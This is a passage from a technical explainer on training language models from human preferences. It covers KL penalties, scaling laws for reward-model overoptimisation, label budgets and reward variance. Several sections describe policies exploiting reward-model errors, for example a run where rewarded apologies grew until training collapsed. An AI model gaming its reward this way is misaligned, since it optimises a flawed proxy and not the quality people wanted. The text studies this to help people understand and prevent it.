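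Online collection also made careless labelling harder to catch in time. By the time the labelling company identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead. A team would train a reward model, freeze it while training the policy, then collect labels on the new policy's output and repeat the process.

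### The KL penalty and the pretrained start

Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy $\pi$ on the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, in nats. The constant $\beta$ is the number of points subtracted per nat. Ziegler's team used 0.03 for Reddit summaries and 0.1 for news. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original model therefore loses 0.21 points on Reddit or 0.69 on news, on a scale where the original model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.

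For the style tasks, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" set a target for the KL divergence between the policy and the original language model, instead of fixing the penalty coefficient $\beta$. The target was 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. After each update, the software raised $\beta$ by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target, or lowered it by up to 2% if the divergence was below.

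The penalty limits how much the policy changes and encourages varied output. In the style tasks, where labellers judged only style, it also kept the continuations coherent and on topic.

Penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy works for language models because a pretrained model already writes fluent text, and a policy that gives much better answers is often only a few nats away. For an Atari policy with random weights, the same penalty would only keep it close to random play.

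The strength of this protection follows from the earlier formula for the best policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a piece of gibberish is originally a trillion times less likely than an ordinary answer. To become equally likely, it must score 2.8 points higher if $\beta = 0.1$, but only 0.8 points higher if $\beta = 0.03$. A frozen reward model can therefore be quite wrong about gibberish without doing harm, as long as the penalty is large enough. It mainly has to be right about text that the original model might plausibly write, which is also the text people labelled.

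A pretrained start gives some protection even without a penalty. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compared a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on a reward that is wrong only for a certain set of outputs. They proved that the two policies stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to training time $T$ if the starting policy gives that set a total probability of at most

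$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error in the reward, and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The result holds because each output's effect on the gradient is proportional to its current probability, so an unlikely output has little influence however high its score. But $T$ is in the exponent, so the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. The proof covers only a linear policy with a single prompt.

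Neither form of protection helps much when the reward model is wrong about ordinary text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training kept reinforcing apologies until the run collapsed. Chat models apologise often, so the policy probably did not have to change much before it was rewarded for this error.

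The policy's starting point also affects which high-scoring behaviour it learns. When Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy first on human-written summaries and then on human preferences, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles.

### How far a policy can safely go

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its start. Their 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which 90,000 were for training. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against them. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score, $R$, followed two simple formulas:

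$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constant $a$ measures how much the policy gains at first, and $b$ measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Each method has its own values for $a$ and $b$. The examples below use invented values.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and the gain is 1.25. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, so it reaches the peak with about 1,400 responses. At $d = 5$, the gain falls to zero.

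For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at a distance of $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where it equals $bd$. The next table keeps $a$ at 1.

| $b$ | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 |

A larger reward model had a similar effect. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao's team could use the same $a$ for every reward model size, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. A larger reward model therefore let the policy move further from its starting point and gain more before quality declined.

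The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results for values up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

More labels also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same labels made little difference. Guessing would give an average loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs, and the reward models' loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. Larger reward models did not need far fewer comparisons to do clearly better than chance, although Gao's team had seen other results that contradicted this.

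A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one started with a higher score and improved less.

The KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the initial policy but not the gold score, so its only benefit was to stop the policy earlier. This result may depend on the training settings, but it fits Coste and colleagues' finding that cautious ensembles with a small penalty worked better than a large penalty alone.

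The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much new labels help. Suppose a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain increases by $b\,d \ln k$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a policy trained to $d = 7.4$ against one frozen reward model ends up no better than it started. With one update halfway, it gains about 2.6. Continual labelling gave the same benefit in the Atari experiments, although Gao's team did not test this calculation.

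Training without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

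### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao's team found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

The argument treats policy training as choosing from a set of random draws. Suppose the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, people have judged at most $2M$ responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. If a fraction $p$ of responses suit a given prompt, the policy has about $2pM$ judged responses to choose from. The best of $n$ draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above average, and setting $n = 2pM$ gives the part of the bound that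 depends on $M$. A separate argument shows that moving the policy $K$ nats can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

In practice, the KL budget should grow with $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget should increase by only about 2.3 nats.

The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons as training data. For each reward model, the team generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the amount of selection that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that amount, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

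Plain $\ln M$ did almost as well as the square-root form, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square-root form was significantly better with the two larger models and noiseless labels. The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is therefore firmer than the evidence for the square root.

The team increased the amount of data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the curve combines the effects of more labels and more varied prompts. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing responses instead of reinforcement learning, and they collected no human labels. Their theory doesn't cover generalisation to responses that nobody compared, which is one of the main things pretraining should improve.

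### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

A reward model also has to score good responses far enough above bad ones for the policy to learn. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the spread of a reward model's scores over a policy's own responses.

Suppose a policy writes four responses equally often. One reward model ranks them correctly but scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Another puts the middle two in the wrong order and scores them 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 1. Policy training raises or lowers the probability of each response in proportion to how far its score is from the average. For the best response, that distance is 0.015 with the first model and 0.575 with the second, so the less accurate model pushes the policy towards the best response about 38 times as strongly.

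Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. The result applies to both true and learned rewards.

The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and five trained reward models, which differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own responses. Another reward model provided the scores treated as true. The test also included a compressed version of these true scores, which ranked all responses correctly but left little difference between their scores. All the scores were put on a common scale before the test.

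| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. It correlated most strongly with an average of the two, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models.

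Accuracy matters more as training continues. With a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Similarly, a public reward model with high variance but poor accuracy produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy tested, but not the largest rise in true reward. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, because only the ranking determines which response is chosen.

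The best reward model also varied from one policy to another, since a reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues got worse policies when the reward model and the policy had different base models. Performance also dropped when the reward model had trained on different prompts from the policy.

Some reward model errors can speed up learning. Shang and colleagues showed that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre response if that response starts out more likely than the best one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this. So the researchers designed accuracy measures that weight each error by how much it would harm a particular policy. These measures usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with those results was sometimes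 weak.

### Whether pretraining makes the scores harder to exploit

None of these studies isolates the effect of the reward model's pretraining on overoptimisation. The Atari reward models started from random weights, but the policies trained against them also had no KL penalty and had to move far from where they started. Gao's reward models, including the smallest with 3 million parameters, all started from pretrained GPT-3 models. Aouad's all started from Qwen3, and Razin's trained reward models started from the same language model as the policy.

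Dou and colleagues come closest to this comparison. Removing their extra stage of reward pretraining made the resulting policies worse, even though the reward models remained competitive at predicting human preferences. But both versions had already learned from ordinary text, so the result shows the value of adding reward pretraining to language pretraining.

A direct test would train two reward models with the same design on the same comparisons, one from pretrained weights and one from random weights. It would then optimise the same pretrained policy against each, with the same KL penalty, and compare the true quality of the resulting policies at each KL distance from the starting policy. The reward model trained from random weights would probably be less accurate, so a second version would give it enough extra comparisons to match the other's accuracy. If the policy still exploited it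 at a smaller KL distance, pretraining would be making the reward model more robust in a way that accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't measure.
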